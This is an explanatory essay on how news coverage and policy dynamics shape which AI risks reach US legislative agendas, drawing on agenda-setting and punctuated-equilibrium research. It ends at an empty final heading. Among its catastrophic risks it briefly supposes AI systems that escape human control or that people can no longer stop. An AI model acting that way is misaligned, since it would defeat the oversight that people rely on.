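# How News Coverage Shapes Which AI Risks Reach the Legislative Agenda

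## Legislative agendas, news coverage and the question of influence

A legislature can work on only a small number of problems at once. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems gain attention and others do not, and many think news coverage plays a part in it. Researchers, companies and campaigners warn of many risks from artificial intelligence (AI), including fake sexual images, chatbots that harm children, biased decisions about hiring and housing, lost jobs, higher electricity bills, new biological weapons and machines that escape human control. Lawmakers have taken up some of these risks and done little about others.

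American states have addressed AI risks unevenly. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws and 28 laws on data centres that states had enacted that year by 1 July. Legislators were most active on companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with their users, introducing more than 100 bills and enacting 14. Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated decisions, nearly disappeared, and Colorado heavily cut back the law it had passed in 2024. Only Illinois was close to joining California and New York, which had enacted safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, in 2025.

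Federal policy has been selective too. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a survey of 684 federal AI documents with major activity between January 2020 and January 2026, found that security, robustness and governance came up more often than most socioeconomic, environmental and emerging risks. It also found that the pattern in the documents differed from the judgements of 272 experts on which sectors of the economy were most vulnerable. Expert concern alone does not seem to explain what government takes up, and neither does the gravity of the warnings. In late September 2026, some people were warning of a threat to humanity's existence, yet the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

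### The media, public and legislative agendas

The media agenda is the order of importance that news organisations give to issues. Researchers measure it by counting stories, space and airtime over a week, a month or a year. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, describes this agenda as the result of countless daily decisions by many journalists and their supervisors, so the word "agenda" does not imply a plot. The public agenda is the order of importance that citizens give to issues. Pollsters usually measure it with some version of a long-standing Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country.

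Weiss (2009) recounts in *Agenda-Setting Theory* that the communication scholars Everett Rogers and James Dearing argued for adding a policy agenda, the ranking of issues that governments act on. The legislative agenda is a legislature's part of the policy agenda and consists of the problems the legislature is working on, as seen in bills, hearings, debates and votes.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first empirical test of agenda-setting in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on. They also analysed the political news in the nine outlets those voters used: four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking in the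 news almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw concluded that people learn from the news both what has happened and how much importance to attach to an issue. They quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

Researchers usually express the match between two such rankings as a correlation, where +1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. McCombs says there have been more than 300 later studies and that the vast majority of comparisons give +.50 or better. Some are weaker, such as the +.39 found in a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, Japan. In Buenos Aires in 1997, the correlation rose from +.43 in September to +.80 in October as an election approached.

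The effect also depends on the audience, and is strongest among people who find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it. In one set of results, the correlation with newspaper coverage was +.68 for people with a high need for guidance and +.29 for those with a low need. AI is new and hard to follow, so by this reasoning news about it should influence people more than news about familiar subjects, at least if they think AI concerns them. Even heavy coverage does not always convince people that a subject matters. American media covered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, but most of the public refused to treat it as relevant to how well he governed.

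All of this evidence concerns the public. Legislators also have party leaders, donors, lobbyists and committee work to think about, so applying a finding about Chapel Hill voters to Congress requires separate evidence.

### How much coverage, and what kind

Two newspapers can give a risk the same amount of space and leave readers with different ideas of what the problem is. This can happen because of framing, which means describing an issue in a way that stresses some aspects of it and so suggests how to understand the problem. McCombs treats framing as a further level of agenda-setting, in which the media rank the aspects of an issue as well as the issues themselves. In a study of a plan for a large artificial lake in Indiana, the emphasis on six aspects of the project in local newspapers correlated at +.71 with the emphasis in residents' ideas about it. A Japanese study of eight aspects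 of global environmental problems found a correlation of +.78.

The framing of news stories about data centres could affect which laws seem appropriate. If a newspaper runs twenty stories about them in a month and most are about household electricity bills, the problem looks like one of consumer protection, and a law on electricity rates looks like the answer. If most are about water, the obvious remedy is different. States have passed laws of both types. Brennen describes an Oklahoma act that aims to make data centres cover the costs they impose on utilities, and an Idaho measure that limits where they can buy water for cooling. Counting stories would not show this difference, so a study of press influence on AI law needs to measure the volume and framing of coverage separately.

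### From a statement to a law

Members of Congress can respond to a risk with very different levels of seriousness. The response that takes the least effort is a statement, such as a speech, a letter or a social media post. In September 2026, for example, some House Democrats called on Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific policies.

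Introducing a bill takes work, but any member of Congress can do it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed Kennedy's proposal beside a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Bernie Sanders's effort to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). None had a timetable for a vote.

Bills go to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing where members question witnesses. Committees also hold hearings on subjects for which no bill exists. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, reports that 18 witnesses testified at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between 2017 and 2025, general AI governance had the most witnesses, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. Three witnesses testified on energy in the House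 over the same period.

After a hearing, the committee may amend a bill and vote to send it on. The bill then needs time before the full chamber, known as the floor, whose timetable party leaders largely control. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of the eleven would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. That week the House passed a different bill, on what data centres pay for power, according to an Associated Press item that ran beside Saxena's article. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in the same form and get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

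Very few measures get that far. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a running count by a bill-tracking service, listed 19,835 measures introduced in the 2025–26 Congress as of November 2026, of which 140, or about 0.7 per cent, had completed the process. The previous Congress completed 275 of 19,315, or 1.4 per cent, and the Congress of 2009–10 completed 311 of 10,964, or 2.8 per cent. Members now introduce far more measures and enact fewer. The totals appear to include resolutions that could never become law, so an ordinary bill's chances are a little better than these percentages.

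The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws for the first session of the 2025–26 Congress, and its *Public Laws* lists 77 for the second, up to 23 November 2026. Of these 149 laws, only the Take It Down Act of May 2025 has a title that names an AI risk. Its full title mentions "technological deepfakes", which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI.

Bill titles do not show every proposal, because members often add theirs to larger bills. Representative Chris Deluzio told TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, that he gets provisions into "must-pass" legislation such as the defence bill, where they do not appear as his own bills. The defence act for 2026 fills 1,259 of the 2,008 pages of law from the first session, so it could contain many AI clauses that a title search would miss.

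State bills are much more likely to become law than federal ones. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, put the 2025 totals at more than 1,000 AI bills and roughly 100 laws. Other trackers found more laws that year. Stanford HAI found 150, even though it counted only those with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their final text, and Brennen found 159. On any of these counts, a rise in state bills is a better sign of coming law than a rise in federal ones. In Congress, introducing a bill mainly shows what a member wants to be seen working on. Hearings and votes are stronger evidence of priority, because they take time the committee or chamber could have spent on something else.

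### Near-term harm and catastrophic risk

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do or are about to do, such as sexual deepfakes and the danger that companion chatbots pose to young people. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. According to Stanford HAI, American lawmakers and regulators began to look harder at companion chatbots in 2025, after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to an AI companion.

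Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. One example is AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, a danger that a report for California's governor raised in June 2025. Another is a superintelligent system that people can no longer stop.

Some risks, such as cyberattacks, fall in both groups. Criminals might use AI to break into a hospital's computers and steal patient records, which is a near-term harm. An attack with the same tools on power and water supplies across a country could kill a great many people. Anyone who sorts news stories or bills into the two groups has to decide where cyberattacks go, and that decision can change the totals. The labels also don't show which risks deserve more attention, since a near-term harm can be severe and a catastrophe may be unlikely.

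### Why coverage and legislation might rise together

If news stories and bills about an AI risk both increase in the same year, one explanation is that legislators read about the harm, or hear about it from constituents who have, and draft bills in response. This extends McCombs and Shaw's argument from voters to legislators. If this explanation is right, a serious risk that reporters neglect may never reach the legislative agenda.

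Lawmakers may instead be driving the coverage. Weiss notes that some scholars count politicians and public relations practitioners among the people who shape the media agenda, and a new bill or an angry hearing is itself news. Stanciuc's article on the kill-switch bill appeared on a Tuesday, the day before Kennedy planned to introduce it. The senator's plan prompted the story, but a researcher who ordered stories and bills by date might conclude that the press had prompted the senator.

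Reporters and lawmakers may also be reacting to the same event. A major earthquake or an act of war can put an issue on the media, public and policy agendas without any of them influencing the others. The spread of generative AI tools in late 2022 may be one such event. Stanford HAI links it to the faster growth in the number of witnesses at hearings that followed, and it also gave journalists more to write about. If the tools caused both increases, less coverage would not have meant fewer hearings. The chatbot suicide is harder to classify because the death happened independently of the press, but most legislators could have learned of it only through the news.

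Finally, coverage and legislation may reinforce each other, a process Rogers and Dearing called agenda building. For example, a newspaper investigation leads to a hearing, the testimony makes headlines, and the headlines persuade another member to write a bill. Different explanations may hold for different AI risks, or for different parts of one case. An event might put chatbots on a legislature's agenda, while press coverage determines whether members treat them as a problem of child safety or of consumer protection. Statistical tests of influence are meant to distinguish these explanations, mostly by timing, but timing can mislead, as the kill-switch article shows. Feedback between press and legislature could also turn slight interest into many bills within months. That would fit the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly.

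## Why policy attention moves in bursts

In the early 1990s, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which says that policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes quickly. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes the same pattern in species. If the theory applies to AI, coverage of a risk could grow for years without prompting a hearing, and then a little more coverage could prompt dozens.

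### How a quiet issue reaches the whole legislature

The theory starts from a limit on attention. A person can think consciously about only one thing at a time, and a legislature acting as a whole can handle only a few. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how governments cope by leaving most issues to small groups of specialists, such as the committee members, officials and lobbyists who deal with farm prices. This lets thousands of issues move forward at once, mostly out of public view.

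When one interest dominates a group of policy specialists, Baumgartner and Jones call the group a policy monopoly. It depends on a favourable policy image, which is the dominant public understanding of an issue, including both facts and emotional tone. While outsiders accept that image, they have little reason to interfere. The specialists respond to complaints with small adjustments, so policy changes little. This is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat holding a room at one temperature.

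A new public image of an issue can break the monopoly over it. Nuclear power lost its protection when opponents replaced an image of economic progress with one of danger, and people who had left the subject to experts then felt entitled to a say. Similarly, when chatbots are seen as a danger to children rather than as ordinary software, many lawmakers outside the technology committees have a reason to step in.

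The newcomers often work in a different venue. A venue is any body with authority to decide the issue, such as a committee, a court or a state legislature. Campaigners who lose in one venue can try another, and a problem stalled in Congress may advance in the states. A change of venue can also backfire. When groups defending immigrants' rights won cases in national courts in Europe, their conservative opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

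Once several venues are involved, hearings can generate headlines that lead to more hearings, a loop that Rogers and Dearing called agenda building. This is positive feedback, in which a modest change makes further change more likely. American crime policy went through it in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of people naming it as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together as riots spread through major cities. Congress passed a large crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three was the main cause, so the case does not show that the press drove Congress.

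A burst of attention usually leaves behind new agencies, budgets and rules, and a new group of specialists takes over after the public loses interest. But a burst does not guarantee a new law, because opponents can still block or weaken a proposal after it reaches the agenda.

### Overlooked signals and slow rules

Baumgartner and Jones use "friction" to mean whatever stops a government from responding to problems in proportion to their size. Some friction is cognitive. Lawmakers receive far more information than they can use, so they tend to rely on one or two indicators and overlook the rest. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. There was plenty of information about problems at the prison, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters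 published photographs.

Institutional friction comes from rules. A lawmaker who understands a problem still needs a committee, two chambers and a president to agree. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates this with Social Security, the federal pension programme. After major amendments in 1939, Roosevelt and Truman both pressed for expansion, members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, and committees held hearings, but Congress made only two very minor changes before 1950. It then raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended coverage to many more workers. Real spending had grown by 3 per cent in the year before the reform, and it grew by 25 per cent and then 37 per cent in the next two years.

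The two kinds of friction can compound each other. Jones and Baumgartner showed this with a simple simulation in which they cubed the strength of each incoming signal twice, first to represent the limits of human attention and then to represent the rules. The first step reduces a signal of 0.5 to 0.125 and raises a signal of 2 to 8. The second step reduces the weaker signal to about 0.002 and raises the stronger one to 512. They acknowledge that the choice of a cube is arbitrary. The important result is the general pattern, in which weak signals are reduced and strong ones are amplified.

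### A worked example of a threshold

Jones and Baumgartner also built a model that runs over time, with a new signal each period. If that signal and the backlog of earlier, unanswered signals together pass a threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise it responds only in part or not at all, and the unanswered remainder joins the backlog. Good news can cancel some of this pressure.

The simplified example below uses invented numbers. Newspapers publish 10 stories about an AI risk in the first quarter, and the quarterly count rises by 10 each quarter. A legislature without friction would hold one hearing for every 10 stories. The legislature in the last column holds no hearings until the backlog passes 250 stories, then holds all the overdue ones at once.

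| Quarter | New stories | Backlog, including new stories | Hearings without friction | Hearings with a threshold of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 210 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 70 | 280 | 7 | 28 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 170 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 270 | 10 | 27 |

Each legislature holds 55 hearings in total. News coverage grows by 10 stories in quarter 7, as it does in every other quarter, but the number of hearings jumps from none to 28, four times as many as that quarter's stories alone would justify. The jump comes from the backlog accumulated over earlier quarters, so an observer who looked for a dramatic event in quarter 7 to explain it would not find one.

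The example also shows how a study could miss the influence of the press. It assumes that news stories cause every hearing in the table, but the correlation between stories and hearings in the same quarter is only about +.52 in the last column, compared with +1 for the legislature without friction. A researcher who stopped collecting data after quarter 6 would conclude that coverage had no effect.

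Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, argue that real thresholds change with circumstances. A war or an economic crisis raises the threshold for everything else, while attention to one problem can lower it for related ones. Suppose the hearings in quarter 7 leave the legislature with expert staff and an interested committee, and the threshold falls to 50 stories. The legislature would then hold 8, 9 and 10 hearings in the last three quarters, as many as a legislature without friction. The same coverage would have had no visible effect on hearings before the burst and a regular effect after it.

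### Measuring bursts with kurtosis

Researchers can't observe friction directly, so they look for the pattern it should leave in data such as federal budgets. They calculate the percentage change in each budget category every year, pool the results, and count how many changes are tiny, moderate and huge.

The benchmark is the normal distribution, or bell curve. A government that weighed many independent signals and responded in proportion should produce policy changes that roughly follow this curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve even when the individual influences do not. In a simulation, Jones and Baumgartner combined five indicators with oddly shaped distributions. When they weighted the indicators equally, the result was close to normal. When they gave one indicator 80 per cent of the weight, as a lawmaker fixed on a single alarming number might,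 the result had a sharper peak and more extreme values.

Kurtosis is a number that summarises this shape. For n changes x₁ to xₙ with average μ, the formula is:

k = [Σ(xᵢ − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / n]²

The numerator of kurtosis is the average of the deviations raised to the fourth power, which gives extreme changes much more weight. The denominator is the square of the variance, so the result doesn't depend on the units. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value usually means a tall peak of very small changes, long tails of very large ones, and few moderate changes.

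Suppose 18 of 20 programmes keep the same budget, one gains 10 per cent and one loses 10 per cent. The average change is 0, the average squared deviation is 10 and the average fourth power is 1,000, so the kurtosis is 1,000 ÷ 10², or 10. If ten programmes had instead gained 5 per cent and the other ten had lost 5 per cent, the kurtosis would be 1.

One extreme value can shift the score a great deal, so researchers use other measures as well. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen estimated how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. A lower figure on this measure, given as tail steepness in the table below, means that very large increases are relatively common. The 2009 study used L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to single extreme values and equals about 0.123 for a normal distribution. The results for the United States since the late 1940s were:

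| Series | Kurtosis (2003 study) | Tail steepness (2003 study) | L-kurtosis (2009 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 | 0.885 | 0.28 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 | 0.647 | 0.27 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 0.575 | 0.33 |
| Laws | 23.81 | 0.448 | 0.25 |
| Budget authority | 85.29 | not comparable | 0.48 |

The figures for news, hearings and laws describe changes in the share that each of 19 policy topics received. The figures for budget authority, the legal permission Congress gives agencies to commit money, describe inflation-adjusted changes in spending categories.

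Every series is far from a normal distribution, and budgets are the furthest. Most budget categories hardly changed in a typical year, while a few changed drastically. Large increases were also more common than large cuts, which suggests that governments move into new areas faster than they withdraw from old ones.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. The 2009 study examined 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium and found that none was normally distributed. Budgets had the highest L-kurtosis in all three countries, although Denmark and Belgium have parliamentary systems, which were expected to respond to voters more directly. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same mixture of tiny and huge changes across many Western democracies, and argues that it follows a mathematical curve called a power function. This last claim is less certain, because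 the graphs that researchers use to identify power functions can mislead, as Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*.

### Does friction grow from news to hearings to laws?

Policy attention should move in larger bursts than news coverage. An editor can move reporters to a new subject within a day, but a hearing needs the consent of more people, and a law needs the consent of more still. Each stage gives opponents another chance to cause delay, so pressure should build for longer before it leads to action.

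Of the three measures, only tail steepness fits this order exactly. On ordinary kurtosis, laws are less bursty than hearings. On L-kurtosis, laws are the least bursty of the five series, and news coverage falls between the two chambers' hearings. The evidence is therefore strong that budgets move in sharper bursts than the other series, but weak on whether laws are burstier than hearings or hearings burstier than news.

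News coverage also moves in bursts, even though newspapers can change the subject easily, which suggests that friction is only part of the explanation. Journalists copy one another, and so do politicians. Jones and colleagues point out that such cascades produce the same long tails as friction does, and their method cannot separate the two. A burst of hearings might therefore reflect pressure that built up while the rules delayed action, or it might copy a burst in the news.

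### Downs's cycle and Kingdon's windows

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed the issue-attention cycle, in which public attention to a problem rises suddenly and then falls. His example was concern about the environment. The cycle has five stages. First, a problem exists but only specialists care about it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and believes a solution is within reach. Third, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost. Fourth, their interest declines. Fifth, the problem settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

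John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, focuses more on what happens inside government. Kingdon argued that a policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. The window may close within weeks or months, so people who want a particular law prepare it in advance and wait for their chance.

Suppose coverage of AI voice scams triples after a notorious fraud. Downs's account predicts that public interest will fade once people learn what a remedy would cost, whether or not lawmakers have acted. On Kingdon's account, a law is likely only if someone has a usable bill ready and political leaders want it. Under punctuated equilibrium, the result depends on whether the stories change the policy image and bring in a new venue. If they do, the response may be larger than the fraud alone would justify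 and may shape policy long after coverage has fallen.

The accounts also differ in how they treat policy change that comes without a rise in news coverage. In Kingdon's model, an election can open a policy window while coverage stays the same. In the threshold model, a backlog that has been growing for years can lead to change. Downs's cycle doesn't obviously account for either case, because it begins with public alarm.

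Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) provides some evidence on what happens after a peak in policy activity. It records 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. In a group of areas that included defence, welfare and transport, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, showed little difference.

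These results fit the claim in punctuated equilibrium that bursts of attention create institutions that outlast them. They are also consistent with Downs, who expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention than before they were discovered. They count against a simpler version of the cycle in which government loses interest as completely as the public does. The measure is rough, though, because a government can reorganise an agency without changing its policy, and vice versa.

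The 2009 study cites British research on the annual speech in which the monarch announces the government's plans. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in the first year of a new government. This suggests that changes of government cause few of the biggest shifts, but it does not disprove Kingdon's theory, because his windows can open for other reasons.

### Explaining bursts without forecasting them

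Critics can fairly object that punctuated equilibrium can explain any outcome after the fact unless researchers can measure in advance the threshold of pressure at which a legislature acts. If the legislature ignores a risk, they can conclude that the threshold was high, and if it suddenly acts, that the pressure must have passed the threshold.

Baumgartner and colleagues, who developed the theory, accept much of this. They write in their 2006 review that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They claim to predict only the overall pattern, in which some policy area is going through a burst at almost any time and extreme changes are far more common than in a bell curve. They compare this with the study of earthquakes. Geologists know roughly how often large earthquakes occur relative to small ones, but cannot say when the next one will strike a particular city.

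This prediction is testable, because normally distributed budgets would have contradicted it. But it is easy to satisfy. Every series in the three-country study fit it, and so did stock market returns, which involve very little institutional friction. A more demanding prediction is that burstiness increases with friction, and the American results for news, hearings and laws are mixed on that.

The tests are even less conclusive for a single case such as AI, because they pool hundreds or thousands of yearly changes across every area of policy, and AI has been a major subject in Congress for only a few years. The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings jumped in 2023 and was still high in 2025, which looks like a burst that settled at a higher level. But Congress could have produced the same figures by responding in proportion to a sudden change in the technology. To tell these explanations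 apart, researchers need to compare the timing of coverage and legislative activity across many issues and measure how much one changes after the other.

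## How far the press moves legislatures on other issues

Researchers have been testing since the mid-1970s whether news coverage changes politicians' priorities. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts only eighteen studies up to the mid-2000s and more than thirty between 2005 and 2015. These studies give good reason to think that coverage affects what politicians talk about and hold hearings on, but there is much less evidence that it affects laws. The main difficulty is ruling out the possibility that lawmakers prompted the coverage, or that a single event prompted both the coverage and the lawmakers' response.

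### What timing can establish

A lagged correlation compares news coverage in one month with hearings in the next. This is better than comparing them within the same month, because hearings in June cannot have caused stories in May unless reporters knew they were coming. But attention tends to persist. If reporters and legislators are both paying attention to a subject in April, they will probably still be doing so through June, so May's stories will correlate with June's hearings even if neither affects the other.

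Vector autoregression, or VAR, deals with persistence by predicting each series from its own past as well as the other's. Let H be the percentage of a month's congressional hearings that concern a topic, and N the percentage of news stories that do. If only the previous month matters, the model has two equations:

Hₜ = a₁ + b₁Hₜ₋₁ + c₁Nₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Nₜ = a₂ + b₂Nₜ₋₁ + c₂Hₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The b coefficients measure persistence, meaning how much of last month's attention carries over. The coefficient c₁ is the predicted change in hearings for each extra percentage point of news the month before, given how many hearings there already were. The coefficient c₂ is the equivalent for predicting news from hearings. The a terms set the baseline for each series, and u and v stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a sudden disaster.

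Suppose b₁ is 0.3, c₁ is 0.2, b₂ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.1, and a topic's share of the news rises by 10 points. Its share of hearings rises by 2 points the next month. In the second month, its share of hearings is still 1.6 points above the original level, with 0.6 carried over from the earlier hearings and 1 due to news coverage that remains elevated. The sum of these monthly effects, 3.6 points after two months, is called the cumulative impulse response.

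If c₁ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, researchers say that news "Granger-causes" hearings, after the economist Clive Granger. The term means only that past news helps predict hearings, which it could do without causing them, just as a falling barometer helps predict rain.

The test provides evidence against the idea that influence runs only from lawmakers to the press, and it can detect feedback, in which both c coefficients are positive. It cannot rule out a shared cause that affects the press and legislatures at different speeds, such as a death that reporters cover within a day and a committee takes up two months later. It can also give a misleading result when reporters anticipate a bill, as with the article that preceded Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill.

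### Whom members of Congress follow

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, applied a vector autoregression (VAR) to Twitter posts from 2013 and 2014. They used software to sort 651,116 posts by members of Congress into topics, kept 46 political issues, and measured how much attention each issue received every day. They did the same for 36 large news outlets and for samples of party supporters, people who followed the news, and the general public. In the model, each group could respond to the others' posts from the previous seven days.

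Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it, and they followed their own supporters most. When Democratic supporters' attention to an issue rose by 10 percentage points for one day, Democrats in Congress increased theirs by a total of about 3 points over the next 15 days. The same rise among the general public predicted a total increase of about 2 points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans. Shifts in news outlets' attention also predicted later shifts in members' attention more strongly than the reverse.

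These figures compare shifts in attention of equal size, but in practice some groups shift more than others. Members of Congress post about politics far more than ordinary citizens do, so they are more likely to make large shifts, and a 10-point jump among the general public would be very unusual. Barberá and colleagues also call their analysis descriptive and acknowledge that unobserved causes could explain the pattern.

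### Media storms and congressional hearings

Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, tested whether front-page coverage in *The New York Times* predicted congressional hearings on 16 domestic topics. They used records of 15,435 hearings and 31,034 front-page stories from 1996 to 2006, and compared each topic's share of hearings with its share of the front page over the previous three months. They controlled for earlier hearings, public concern as measured by Gallup, and how much a few subjects dominated the news.

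Each extra percentage point in an issue's share of the front page predicted a 0.44-point larger share of the hearings. Public concern in the previous month had no detectable effect.

The researchers then asked whether coverage mattered more during a media storm, which they defined as a surge lasting at least a week in which coverage of a subject grew by at least 150 per cent on the previous week and filled at least a fifth of the front page. They found 61 domestic storms, including the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina. With no recent storm, an extra point of coverage predicted 0.26 points more hearings. Each of the previous three months that had a storm added 0.13 to that figure, so two such months doubled it. This fits the threshold idea in punctuated equilibrium theory.

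The storm result is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers analysed storm and non-storm periods separately, the estimates were 0.68 and 0.20, but the difference was only marginally significant. The main model also subtracts 2.4 points of hearings for each storm month. In that model, a topic with a storm gets more hearings than an equally covered topic without one only if it averages more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months. The typical topic averaged 3 per cent, and a single week at 20 per cent would add less than 2 points to a three-month average. The extra effect therefore seems to be limited to exceptionally heavy and sustained coverage. Even with storms included, the model explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in hearings within topics over time.

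A Granger test showed influence in both directions, with stronger evidence for the effect of news on hearings. Advance coverage of hearings is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers found that the press almost never reported planned hearings. But an event such as a hurricane can cause both headlines and hearings, and Walgrave and colleagues do not claim an autonomous media effect. They treat news as one way in which politicians learn about events. They suggest that without a media storm Congress would have held fewer hearings on the collapse of the energy company Enron, and probably none on Terri Schiavo, whose feeding tube was the subject of a court battle. This is conjecture, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the media storm in either case.

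One way round this problem is to compare very similar events that received very different coverage. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes research by Amber Boydstun, who co-wrote the 2017 study, for the 2026 book *Catching Fire in the News*. American police kill many unarmed Black men every year, and almost none of these deaths starts a media storm. Boydstun said the underlying nature of George Floyd's case was no different from the others, although the video was shocking. If she is right, a problem's severity does not fully determine which cases become storms. But researchers can measure the effect of coverage only if the difference in coverage comes from something that has no other influence on policy.

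### Competing news as a natural experiment

In May 1999, a storm in India killed a reported 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

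Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) looked for this pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10 per cent appeared on the network news, and 19 per cent received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Covered disasters were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief. Accounting for the numbers killed and affected reduced the gap to between 13 and 16 points, and some of the remaining gap could reflect severity that the records did not capture.

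They therefore used two instrumental variables, which are variables that change coverage but can affect relief only through coverage. These were the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the time that the networks gave to their three leading stories. Neither should be related to how badly a flood in Asia hurts people, and in the data neither was significantly related to the number of victims.

When the three leading stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. If the lost coverage was the only reason for the lost relief, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 points (3 ÷ 4). Eisensee and Strömberg put the effect at 68 points when they used both instruments and added measures of severity. The standard error is 25 points, so the true effect could be as low as about 20.

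It also applies only to borderline disasters, the ones that make the news when little else is happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to attract relief with or without television, and many small disasters had no chance of it. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

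This design rules out the explanation that officials alert reporters to disasters they already want to help with, because the Olympics are scheduled without regard to disasters. It also rules out the explanation that more severe disasters attract both more coverage and more help. Big news could still distract the officials themselves. However, the result barely changed when the analysis excluded the four most politically charged Games, or when it excluded the third of each year's disasters that faced the most competition from other news, although the second estimate was much less precise.

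Coverage also favoured some kinds of disaster over others. By the study's estimate, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. International coverage leaned heavily towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less towards floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. They did not test whether coverage still affects relief.

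The relief study is the best evidence here that coverage can cause a government to act, but the action was easy to take. During those years, an ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without asking Congress. Passing a law requires far more people to agree. Eisensee and Strömberg also note that the media may have less influence over domestic policy, because citizens know more about it from their own lives.

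### Randomising the news

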